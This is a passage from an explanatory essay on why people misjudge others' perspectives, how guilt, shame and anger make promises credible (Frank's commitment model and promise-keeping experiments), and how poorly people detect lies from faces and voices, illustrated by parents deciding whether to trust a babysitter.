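When people know that someone else's situation differs from their own, they adjust for the difference, but usually not enough. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), argue that people start from their own view and move away from it in small steps, stopping as soon as they reach an answer that seems plausible.

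In their first study, 70 students read stories about a man called Tom and listened to messages he had left on an answering machine. In one, Tom told a friend that he had to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he was. The story showed that Tom had loved the show half the time and hated it the other half. The recording was identical, so a friend who didn't know the story couldn't have told whether Tom was being sarcastic. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students who judged what Tom meant gave averages of 0.61 after the bad experiences and −0.52 after the good ones. Others judged how the uninformed friend would take the message, and gave averages of 0.34 and −0.27. The gap between their two averages was smaller by a little under half, but there should have been no gap.

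Predictions improved when people had more time or a reason to make more effort. When Epley and colleagues gave a new group only three seconds to answer, the group predicted that the friend would hear sarcasm 66 percent of the time after the bad experiences and 28 percent after the good ones. For students who could take their time, the figures were 50 and 45 percent. In another study, students tasted Coke and Pepsi after learning which was which, then estimated what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. The average estimate was 65 percent, or 54 percent among students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate. In a separate test, 50 percent of people could tell them apart.

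Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of ignoring what one knows. In a standard test, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and her sister then moves it to a red one. Adults estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each of four containers. They give the red one a substantial chance, though Vicki has no reason to prefer it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports four experiments in which the average estimate for the red container ranged from 21 to 39 percent. Asking people to imagine themselves in Vicki's place reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

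Emotions cause a similar problem. Van Boven et al. divide the task into two judgements: how one would react in a different emotional state, and how the other person differs from oneself. People can get the first judgement wrong. Parents planning their weekend over lunch may underestimate how frightened they would be at three in the morning, and so expect the sitter to be calmer than they would be themselves. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) studied such gaps between owners and buyers. People ask a higher price for a thing once they own it, and neither owners nor buyers allow enough for how ownership affects the other's view.

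Familiarity doesn't reliably protect against these errors. In *Closeness-Communication Bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues had people follow directions from either a friend or a stranger. Those who followed a friend's directions were more likely to reach for an object that the friend couldn't see. In two further experiments, people overestimated how well they had conveyed the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, and did so more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers suggest that people monitor a stranger's point of view because they know they must, but relax with friends, which would mean that people check their simulations less with those they trust more.

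### Imagining compared with asking

Across 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, participants told to imagine themselves in another person's place judged that person slightly less accurately than a control group given no such instruction. The difference was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, mostly from photographs or short videos, for example by naming the emotion in a face or spotting a fake smile. The next nine included couples who predicted each other's favourite activities and strangers who had just met and predicted which jokes the other would find funny. In a survey of 336 people by the same researchers, about two thirds expected that imagining oneself in the other person's place would improve accuracy.

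The last experiment also tested a more obvious method, asking the other person. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale, including one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

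| Method | Average error (scale points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining being the partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, asking helped, since it practically gave the partners the answers. When they could ask about only half the statements, they did no better than the control group on the other half. More worryingly, people who had asked were barely more confident than people who had only imagined, and confidence had almost no relation to accuracy.

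These experiments show that a deliberate extra effort to imagine another person's perspective adds nothing when it brings no new information. They don't show that simulation is useless, because the control groups also had to judge what someone else was thinking, and many participants were probably imagining it already. In seven of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues told another group to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. This made the predictions more self-centred but not significantly less accurate, as one would expect if one's own view is decent evidence about similar people. An older study found that married couples would have predicted each other better by projecting all their own opinions onto their spouses.

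Simulation is also more accurate when people experience what the other person experienced instead of only imagining it. In an experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley, people guessed how someone else had felt about emotive pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, and others looked at the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, apparently because their own reactions were a good guide to the other person's.

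### Minds that work differently

The reply to Dennett implies a weakness in simulation. If simulating another person doesn't depend on knowing that they are similar, it runs just as smoothly when they aren't. The student from the earlier example could allow for this in her calculation. If she thought there was only an even chance that the other person belonged to a population like hers, her estimate would fall from 67 to 58 percent. A simulation doesn't include that probability. Parents who imagine themselves in a sitter's place will conclude "she would ring the doctor" just as clearly whether or not the sitter shares their fears.

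Simulation can fail with animals because they lack the necessary similarity to us. Someone trying to calm a frightened dog may lean over it, look it in the eye and put an arm round it, as they would to comfort a frightened person. Many dogs find this threatening. Scientific American's *Winnie the Pooh and the Pervasiveness of Egocentric Bias* introduces the work of Epley and colleagues with the same mistake, from the story of Winnie-the-Pooh trying to trap a Heffalump. Pooh and Piglet sincerely want to find the bait that a Heffalump would like best, but each thinks of his own favourite food. General knowledge is a better guide in such cases than this kind of anthropomorphism. Eyal and colleagues remark that a person facing a wild tiger would be unwise to set aside their stereotype of tigers.

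Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, found the same error in science fiction. *Humans in Funny Suits* mocks a universe in which aliens from a thousand planets all look like people in make-up, but its deeper criticism is that they think like people. Yudkowsky counts even a creature made of crystal as a human in a funny suit if it has a human mind. He argues that people evolved to predict other people, the only powerful intelligences their ancestors met, and so don't notice what all humans share. Anthropologists, for example, don't treat it as a discovery that a new tribe eats food and tells stories. When writers invent an alien, they change the things that vary between people, such as customs and temperament, and leave the rest of human psychology in place without realising they have made a choice.

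An unfamiliar mind can still be partly predictable. RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica* takes up the philosopher Aaron Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds", which covers chimpanzees, octopuses and any life that evolved elsewhere. Some of these minds must solve problems that people also face. A chess player can often predict a computer's move by looking for the best one, because both can find a good move in the position. The player couldn't learn from this whether the computer minded losing, and the same caution applies to predicting the conduct of other AI systems. Heal's boundary implies that people can use imagination to follow much of another agent's reasoning, once somebody has found out what the agent wants.

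People sometimes notice when their own perspective is irrelevant to predicting someone else. Epley and colleagues suggest that people may rely on it less when judging members of radically different groups, and use stereotypes instead. Differences are therefore more dangerous when they are hidden. A partner who looks and talks like everyone else gives no warning that they think differently, which is one reason why autistic and non-autistic people can misread each other.

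### Noticing the failure

Since confidence is such a poor guide, someone deciding whether to trust another person needs some other sign that a simulation has gone wrong. The best is a record of predictions written down beforehand, because anyone can explain behaviour afterwards. On evenings when they are still at home, the parents could note what they expect the sitter to do about bedtime, tea and a broken toy, and then see what she does.

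Another sign is how people explain behaviour that surprises them. Participants in the Ross study made more extreme judgements about the character of people who chose differently from themselves. Someone who keeps concluding that a colleague is cold, rude or irrational may be right, but may also be wrongly assuming that the colleague thinks as they do. It also helps to check whether the prediction depends on any facts about the other person. If the parents would have predicted the same response from any sitter, their prediction only shows what they would do themselves.

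The remedy is new information, and the easiest way to get it is to ask the person. Reports from people who have dealt with the person before can also be better than any amount of imagining. For conditions that simulation can't reproduce, such as intoxication or illness, people have to rely on general knowledge. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that asking fails when people lie or don't know their own minds. Both are more likely when somebody wants a job. The sitter's answer to a question about fevers shows whether she knows what to do, but she has every reason to give a good one. To learn whether she would do it, the parents need to see her handle smaller problems while they are close enough to step in.

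## Judging whether guilt, shame and anger stand behind a promise

Suppose the parents ask the sitter to promise to ring them if the child falls ill, whatever the hour. She agrees at once and probably means it. But at three in the morning, keeping the promise would mean waking her employers and perhaps ending their weekend, and nobody would know if she waited until breakfast. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is worth little if its maker will later do better by breaking it, because the other person can often see that in advance. If the parents can't tell whether the sitter would ring, they may stay at home, and even an honest sitter loses the work.

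### Giving up the freedom to cheat

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can solve commitment problems by limiting their own freedom. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a general who burns the bridges behind the army so that the enemy will believe the army can't retreat. Similarly, a merchant can reassure a lender by signing a contract with a penalty for default. Their third example is a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer. A buyer can expect a calm seller to accept a low price eventually rather than lose the sale, but a furious seller might walk away, so the buyer may pay more.

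The seller's rage removes the option of retreat, as a burnt bridge does, even though nobody planned it. The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank both proposed that emotions can work as commitment devices. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a purely selfish person who could choose his own tastes would want a conscience. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank developed the idea in a book, *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

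In Frank's account, guilt makes cheating unattractive even when no one would notice, and anger makes threats believable. Suppose a builder keeps a $500 deposit and does no work, and getting the money back would cost the customer $800 in fees and lost earnings. A builder who expects the customer to consider only the money has no reason to fear a lawsuit. A customer with a known temper might sue anyway and end up $300 worse off than if he had let the matter drop. But because builders expect him to sue, they will seldom cheat him, and he will seldom have to.

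As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank thinks evolution used emotions to keep people honest because people care too much about the present to be guided only by learning that honesty benefits them in the long run. Someone who can keep a deposit today may give little weight to the customers they will lose next year as a result, but guilt is unpleasant straight away. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) adds that, in Frank's account, such emotions may first have helped people control their impulses and only later have produced visible signs that others learned to read.

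Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, prefer to reserve the term "commitment device" for things that people do on purpose. Their example is an alcoholic who is demoted for drinking and posts the demotion letter on the liquor cabinet, to bring back the shame when the resolution weakens. The parents can ask a sitter to sign an agreement, but she can't acquire a conscience on request, so they have to find someone who already has one.

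### Why honest and dishonest people coexist

Frank's model shows what happens when everyone is looking for such a partner. People pair up for a single joint venture with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperators have feelings that stop them from cheating, while defectors always cheat. Whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. If *h* is the cooperators' share of the population, the outcome depends on how easily people can tell the types apart:

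- **They look identical.** Pairs form at random, so a cooperator earns 4*h* on average. A defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 4*h* + 2. Defectors are always ahead by 2, and cooperators die out.
- **Anyone can tell them apart for nothing.** Cooperators choose each other and earn 4. Defectors have only each other, earn 2 and die out.
- **Telling them apart costs 1.** A cooperator who pays for a check finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3, whereas one who takes a chance earns 4*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 75 percent.

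When checking a partner lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1, the share of cooperators moves towards 75 percent from either side. Below 75 percent, cooperators check their partners and earn 3 while defectors earn 2, so the cooperators' share grows. Above it, cooperators earn more without checking, so they stop. Defectors then earn 2 more than cooperators again, and the cooperators' share falls. At 75 percent, some cooperators must check and others not. Cooperators earn 3 there whether or not they check, but defectors would earn 2 if all cooperators checked and 5 if none did.

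Neither universal honesty nor universal cheating is stable. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check for cheats, so the first one would earn 6 every time. If everyone cheated, a few honest people could seek each other out and earn 3 while everyone else earned 2.

The 75 percent figure depends on invented payoffs, so it does not estimate how many people are honest. If checking reduces a cooperator's payoff by *c*, the share settles at 1 − *c*/4, which is 90 percent when *c* is 0.4 and 60 percent when it is 1.6. If *c* is more than 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors, and honesty disappears. The model therefore depends heavily on whether people can spot cooperators, which researchers have tested separately.

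### Guilt and other reasons for keeping a promise

The model also assumes that some people have feelings strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this with students in California. Player A could stay out of a partnership, in which case both players got $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or keep $10 and roll a die. A roll of 1 left A with nothing, and any other roll gave A $12. So if A got nothing, A couldn't be sure that B had cheated.

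Without messages, 44 percent of Bs rolled, though a selfish B never would. When B could first send A a written message, 67 percent rolled. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid $7. Across the two versions with messages from B, 79 percent of the Bs who wrote a promise rolled, compared with 33 percent of those who wrote no promise. Messages from A to B made no significant difference.

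Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, meaning that people feel guilty when they give others less than they believe those others expected. Suppose B thinks that A puts the chance of a roll at *τ*. A roll is worth $10 to A on average (5/6 of $12), so B believes that A expects 10*τ* dollars and will be disappointed by that amount if B cheats. If *γ* measures how sensitive B is to guilt, cheating is worth 14 − 10*γτ* to B and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls if *γτ* is greater than 0.4. If B thinks A is 80 percent confident, *γ* has to be above 0.5, but if B thinks A is only 40 percent confident, it has to be above 1. On this theory, a promise makes B more likely to roll because B believes it has raised A's expectations, so cheating would make B feel guiltier.

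In every version of the experiment, the Bs who rolled gave higher estimates of what A expected of them than the Bs who didn't. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because trustworthy people may assume that others can tell they are trustworthy, and may be more willing to write promises. A wish to impress the experimenters is a less likely explanation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, which was meant to rule out concern about an onlooker's opinion. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

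Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, tested a rival explanation, that people care about keeping their word whatever anyone expects. Pairs of German students exchanged messages, and the computer then chose one of each pair to make B's decision and gave half of these deciders a new partner. These students could read any promises their new partner had received, but the partner didn't know about the switch and so had the same expectations as before. Students who had made a promise rolled 73 percent of the time if they still had their original partner, but only 54 percent of the time if their new partner had received a promise from someone else, although they thought these partners expected about as much. The lower rate was close to the 52 percent among students who kept their partner and had promised nothing.

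Something similar happens when a manager promises a customer a refund and then leaves the company. The successor may know exactly what the customer expects, but she didn't make the promise herself.

Vanberg's experiment never varied expectations for people deciding whether to keep their own promises, so it doesn't show that expectations are irrelevant. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) did vary them in *Promises and expectations*, with 280 students in Los Angeles. After a student had sent any promise, a random device gave her either a 5/6 or a 1/6 chance of being able to pay. The recipient knew the odds but not whether she was able to pay, and so had reason to expect less when the odds were poor. Students who had promised decided how much they would give at each of the odds if they were able to pay. On average, they gave $7.08 out of a possible $12 when the odds were good and $6.48 when they were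 poor. Among students who had made no promise, the odds had no significant effect. Expectations therefore seem to matter a little, mainly to people who helped to create them.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both factors in one experiment. They repeated Vanberg's design in Rome, but told the students beforehand that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 percent. Students who received a promise trusted it less when a switch was likely. The table shows how often students who had made a promise rolled, depending on whether their partner had received that promise or another student's.

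| Experiment | Own promise | Someone else's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | 73% | 54% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, high expectations | 51% | 47% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, low expectations | 58% | 28% |

In the Rome experiment, higher expectations did not make people more likely to keep their own promises, which counts against guilt aversion as the main explanation. But having made the promise themselves made a significant difference only when expectations were low, and expectations did affect people dealing with a promise someone else had made. The team later doubled the sample to 384 students. *Guilt aversion and moral commitment* (2024), by Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, reports that other people's expectations influenced men more and moral commitment influenced women more. The paper also mentions Kleinknecht's 2019 replication of Vanberg's experiment, which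 found evidence of guilt aversion but no significant difference between men and women in commitment.

The results vary too much to say with confidence how much of anyone's promise-keeping comes from each motive, though both probably exist. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identify three motives in their experiments, including a feeling of duty that doesn't depend on what the other person expects.

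The evidence that promises change behaviour is stronger than the evidence about why. *Promises on the go* describes field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one, 63 percent of those who had promised to pay back at least half of €4 did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable consequences. In a control group that was simply given the choice of returning money, only 22 percent paid any back.

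Wording also matters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. People may find it harder to break a promise they wrote themselves. Making customers tick a box marked "I promise" probably does little to make them feel bound by conscience.

### Shame and anger

Guilt concerns what someone has done to another person, while shame concerns how others will see them for it. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues tested whether shame follows other people's likely reactions. They asked some people how badly they would think of someone who did various discreditable things, and asked others how much shame they would feel if they had done them. The two sets of answers matched closely in the United States, India and Israel. If shame works like this everywhere, it can enforce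 promises in any society, but only promises that people there think it disgraceful to break. A visitor who counts on shame to make the locals punctual may be mistaken, because they may not find lateness shameful.

Shame is also weaker when nobody will find out, although people can feel some of it when they imagine an audience. Researchers have wondered whether some societies depend mainly on guilt and others mainly on shame and reputation. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025) investigated this in an experiment with 7,978 participants and found that guilt motivated prosocial behavior across countries. Excuses can weaken both guilt and shame. Grubiak (2025) points out that a good excuse protects a promise-breaker's reputation and may also let them keep thinking well of themselves. The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gave every B an excuse that protected their reputation,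 since A could attribute an empty envelope to bad luck.

Anger enforces a promise through the person it was made to. The standard test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Responders often reject offers of less than half, though they would get more money by accepting. Proposers who expect such anger have a selfish reason to be fair.

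Reed and DeScioli describe an online experiment of this kind, with a dollar at stake, in which the proposer first saw a short video of the responder and a written demand. When the responder demanded 70 percent, proposers offered more if her face was angry than if it was neutral. When she demanded 50 percent, her expression made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed that she would reject less than half. The angry face thus made an implausible threat more believable, rather than just intimidating people in general. But the responder was a trained actress following a script, so the experiment shows that people treat anger as a commitment even when it is acted.

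### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Frank's theory has met two main objections, one to its mathematics and one to its reliance on visible signs. Ross and Dumouchel (2004) make the first in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*. They argue that Frank must be assuming something like the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", in which rational people cooperate with others who are disposed to cooperate, even though each would gain by defecting. Following the game theorist Ken Binmore, they hold that this idea is mathematically inconsistent. The payoffs in a true prisoner's dilemma already include everything the players care about, so a player who prefers to cooperate isn't in one.

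Suppose, using Frank's own numbers, that cheating a cooperator brings guilt equal to a loss of 3. Cheating is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 from mutual cooperation. Against a defector, though, defecting still yields 2 and cooperating yields nothing. Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can serve as commitment devices in such games.

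Most of Frank's theory survives if we distinguish material payoffs from the payoffs people feel. The material payoffs, which determine which type of person becomes more common, are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. The felt payoffs, which determine what people do, are those of an assurance game. But the objection does show that guilt-prone people may still cheat if they expect others to cheat them. If *q* is the chance that the other player will cooperate, a guilty cooperator gets 4*q* by cooperating and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) by defecting, so cooperating is better only if *q* is above two thirds. A sitter who suspects that the parents won't pay her in full may feel much less bound by her promise.

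Ross and Dumouchel also want to replace Frank's psychology with the view that emotions are social signals rather than inner states, and that their meaning depends on cultural conventions. This fits the angry house seller, whose tantrum works only if the buyer knows how to interpret it. It seems a poorer fit for the students who kept promises in a double-blind experiment, where nobody could receive a signal.

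### Mimics

The other objection is that some people might show the sign without having the feeling. Biologists illustrate the problem with an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. The gene spreads until a mutant appears with the beard but without the kindness. This "falsebeard" accepts everyone's help and gives none, so it soon replaces the original. In Frank's model, a defector who could pass every check would earn 6 each time, while the cooperators who checked would earn 3. According to Koliofotis, Frank's 1987 model avoids this outcome only by leaving such defectors out, without explaining why they couldn't exist.

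Koliofotis defends Frank by treating sympathy as the trait that evolves. Sympathy may cause both the kind act and the facial expression, whereas the green-beard story treats the beard and the kindness as separate traits that happen to go together. A mutation that stopped the kindness by removing sympathy would also remove the expression, so its carriers would look different from cooperators, at least on average. Critics may reply that the brain could have separate mechanisms for the feeling and the expression, which evolution could alter independently. Koliofotis answers that evolution usually modifies existing structures, so the two mechanisms probably share parts.

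This answers the falsebeard well if feeling and sign are linked so closely, which Koliofotis leaves for experiments to test. It works less well against human deceivers, who can learn to imitate a sign without any mutation, as the actress did. Collins doubts that faking emotion takes much effort, and notes that many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may stay rare because people find them out and remember, in which case reputation matters more than expressions. Binmore (2006) is more dismissive, and treats the idea that involuntary expressions reliably reveal people's dispositions as an old, recurring mistake.

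Still, the theory can hold even if the signs are imperfect. If mimics only make checking harder, they raise its cost. A rise from 1 to 1.6 would lower the share of honest people from 75 to 60 percent. Honesty disappears from the model only if mimics push the cost above 2.

### How guilt could pay without a visible sign

Guilt is a poor candidate for a reliable sign because, as O'Connor (2016) points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, it has no standard facial expression or posture, unlike joy, fear or anger. She therefore looks for circumstances in which guilt would benefit people even if nobody could see it. One is a group whose members return favours and punish selfishness. A hunter who would feel guilty about keeping all the meat shares it, receives meat from others later and avoids punishment. Another is a group in which most people already cooperate and the joint project is an assurance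 game, meaning that each person does best by cooperating as long as enough others do. There, guilt stops people from giving up the benefits of cooperation for a short-term gain, such as an afternoon's rest.

O'Connor's most interesting case is apology. Two people who answer each betrayal with another can ruin a good relationship over a single lapse. An apology could stop this, but if apologies require no sacrifice, a cheat can keep apologising and stealing. In her example, Bob earns one cupcake a day at Allison's factory and steals an extra one. He offers to clean the whole factory as an apology. This would not be worthwhile for someone who meant to steal again the next day, but it would be for someone who hoped to keep the job for life. People who feel guilty tend to punish themselves, give presents and accept punishment, and these sacrifices make their apologies believable. If Allison can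 tell even slightly whether Bob is remorseful, cleaning one floor may be enough.

An experiment in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) fits part of this account. Players made promises in a trust game, then unexpectedly learned that there would be a second game. The emotions they reported after the first game helped predict who apologised and who was willing to trust again.

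In most of these cases, guilt benefits the person who feels it because the same people will meet again, so Hardin could say that encapsulated interest explains them. But a person who develops a conscience among neighbours may still have it when dealing with a stranger they will never meet again. O'Connor sets aside possible benefits to whole groups, which Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey have explored. On that approach, guilt might spread because groups of guilt-prone people do better than other groups, even if it puts each member at some disadvantage. O'Connor's models work equally well whether people inherit guilt or learn it from those around them, so we can't tell from them which happened.

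### Questions to ask of a promiser

Before relying on a promise, it helps to ask what its maker would feel on breaking it, and whether that would outweigh the gain at the moment of temptation. For the sitter, the gain is the relief of avoiding an awkward call in the middle of the night. The parents can reduce it by telling her that they would much rather be woken for nothing than miss a fever. This is easier than making her more prone to guilt, and it works even if they have misjudged her.

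She is more likely to feel bound if she gave her word herself, in her own words, than if an agency promised on her behalf. It may also help if she knows how much the parents are counting on her. An obvious excuse ("I didn't want to disturb you") would make her feel less guilty about breaking the promise, so the parents should rule it out beforehand. If guilt depends on how badly the other person is let down, it is least reliable where someone can gain a lot by letting many people down slightly, as when a clerk rounds a thousand bills up by a few cents.

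Shame gives her another reason to keep the promise if people whose opinion she values would hear that she broke it and think it disgraceful. The parents' anger does too, if she believes they would act on it. Someone who feels no guilt has only these outside reactions and any formal penalties as reasons to keep a promise. A company has no feelings, so the questions apply to the employee who will have to keep its promise, who may not be the one who made it.

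## Reading faces, voices and behaviour for signs of honesty

The parents can ask the sitter for a promise, but an unreliable sitter would promise too. So they will probably watch her face and listen to her voice as she answers. People do this with almost everyone they consider trusting. Frank's theory that moral emotions make promises believable works only if others can sometimes tell who has those emotions.

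### Why an involuntary sign would be informative

Honest and dishonest people can both say "you can trust me", so the words are poor evidence either way. A blush could be better evidence because people can't produce or prevent one at will. Suppose parents ask a babysitter whether their child went to bed on time, and they expect a one in five chance that she will lie. If she blushes 40 percent of the time when she lies and 10 percent of the time when she tells the truth, a blush multiplies the odds of a lie by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so she is now as likely to be lying as telling the truth.

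If she learned to suppress half of her guilty blushes, a blush would only double the odds, and the chance of a lie would rise to a third. But a sign can also be useless when nobody controls it. If she is shy and blushes 40 percent of the time when an employer questions her, whether or not she is lying, the blush is no evidence about bedtime. A sign's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears in liars than in honest people, and control is only one way that difference can shrink.

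### Whether expressions match emotions

*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) disputes the common assumption that each basic emotion has its own universal facial expression, which appears unless someone hides it. In one of the paper's examples, a friend scowls when asked about the weather. The weather may be terrible, or she may think the question is silly, have more important things on her mind, or still be upset about yesterday's argument. Unlike a word such as "dog", which has a fairly fixed meaning, a scowl has to be interpreted from its context. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reached a related conclusion in a 2019 review. They accepted that people scowl in anger or smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but found too much variation between cultures, situations and individuals for an observer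 to read the emotion reliably from the face.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) make a modest case for reading faces. They agree that people also move their faces to talk, eat and breathe, and that no expression corresponds one-to-one with lying. They argue that an expression shows that a speaker has something in mind beyond the words. Someone who looks angry while praising a colleague may be lying, but may also be angry at the question or the person asking it.

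Even if parents deciding whether to trust a sitter correctly see fear in her face, they don't know whether she is afraid of being caught or of being wrongly suspected.

### How well people detect lies

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents on lie detection, covering 24,483 judges. The judges had no special training or equipment and had to decide whether each statement was true. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, and did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. Speakers also looked more deceptive when they were motivated to be believed, so an honest person with a lot at stake may look dishonest.

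A recent experiment gives little reason to think that seeing a speaker helps people judge honesty. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people to judge whether eight accounts of bad experiences were true. Half were invented. Some participants watched a video, some heard only the sound and others read a transcript. Participants recognised truths much better than lies, but the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

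Professional experience doesn't seem to make people good at detecting lies. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a study in which experienced American police officers began barely above chance. After eight hours of training in how to assess the details of a statement, they were correct about 90 percent of the time. However, Brennen and Magnussen caution that a single laboratory produced much of the evidence for the method. The officers also judged audio statements rather than live interviews, and a sophisticated suspect could learn what they were listening for. The training concerned what people said, so the improvement isn't evidence that reading faces works.

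*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Bond, found that people do badly mainly because the signs of lying are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong ones. When asked, people tend to say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their actual judgements (−0.15). They were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). The behaviour that made people seem dishonest overlapped considerably with the behaviour that really distinguished liars, so people's intuitions were better than their stated beliefs. Explicit knowledge was also poor in a study by Bogaard and colleagues, whose participants as a group recognised only two of the ten valid verbal signs of lying or truthfulness on a list.

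In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues to deception, and Bogaard and colleagues report that nearly 75 percent had no relationship with it. Researchers usually express the strength of a cue as *d*, the difference between the averages for liars and truth-tellers divided by the typical spread within each group. Matsumoto and Wilson quote a later review of the same results, in which only 14 of the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined were significant. Their values of *d* ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, and those with a nonverbal element averaged 0.26. If a cue of that average strength follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, even someone who used it perfectly would classify only about 55 percent of statements correctly when half are lies, which makes people's actual score of 54 percent unsurprising.

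The true figures may be lower still. Brennen and Magnussen describe simulations, published by Timothy Luke in 2019, showing that if journals slightly favour positive results, the published findings are what we would expect even if none of these cues helped people spot a lie. Luke also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked.

### The quarrel over microexpressions

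Some researchers and trainers hope to detect deception from microexpressions, very brief expressions that are supposed to reveal an emotion someone is trying to hide. Patterson and colleagues argue that they are too rare and ambiguous to be useful. One early study found them in only 2 percent of expressions, and a later one found that they did not distinguish truthful people from deceitful ones.

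Matsumoto and Wilson reply that critics often cite the 2003 analysis against microexpressions, which no peer-reviewed study had tested by then. Most of the lies in that analysis also had no serious consequences for the liar. When the liars had a stronger motive to succeed, the difference in vocal pitch rose to a *d* of 0.59. The analysis considered each cue separately, whereas a later one found that combinations of cues could identify lies with nearly 68 percent accuracy.

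Matsumoto and a colleague studied microexpressions in checkpoint interviews in which some people were hiding a malicious intention. Earlier researchers had looked for expressions lasting about a twenty-fifth of a second. Matsumoto and his colleague tried maximum durations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, and found that expressions within the three longer limits distinguished liars from truth-tellers. Liars showed more of these expressions when they had to lie than when they answered questions that gave them no reason to, while truth-tellers showed no such increase. Comparing each person with their own behaviour partly answers the objection that honest people also feel stress in interviews.

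The result is interesting, but another team needs to repeat it with a limit fixed in advance, since testing four limits gives more chances of finding a difference. Half a second is also close to the two thirds of a second at which ordinary expressions begin. Matsumoto and Wilson both work for Humintell, a company that offers training in reading behaviour, and they disclose this. The 68 percent figure describes how well a statistical formula performs once researchers have coded the behaviour, not how well parents could do in a conversation at home. Such formulas also often perform better on the data used to build them than on new cases.

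### Believing people by default

People are bad at catching lies, yet they believe most of what they hear. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. In Bond and DePaulo's averages, judges believed 61 percent of the truths and 53 percent of the lies, even though the researchers had asked them to look out for lies. In ordinary conversation, people often don't consider that they might be hearing a lie.

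The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people are usually honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners therefore presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world without this presumption, where everyone has to assess every piece of information they receive and communication bogs down. A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, describes belief more as an informed guess, in which people use clues about the speaker when they have good ones and otherwise rely on what they know about the situation. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two theories. Both allow that believing people can be sensible even for someone who can't detect lies.

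A calculation shows how sensible it can be. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 statements are lies and that a listener has the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found.

| | Listener says "lie" | Listener says "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 lies | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| 950 truths | 370.5 | 579.5 |

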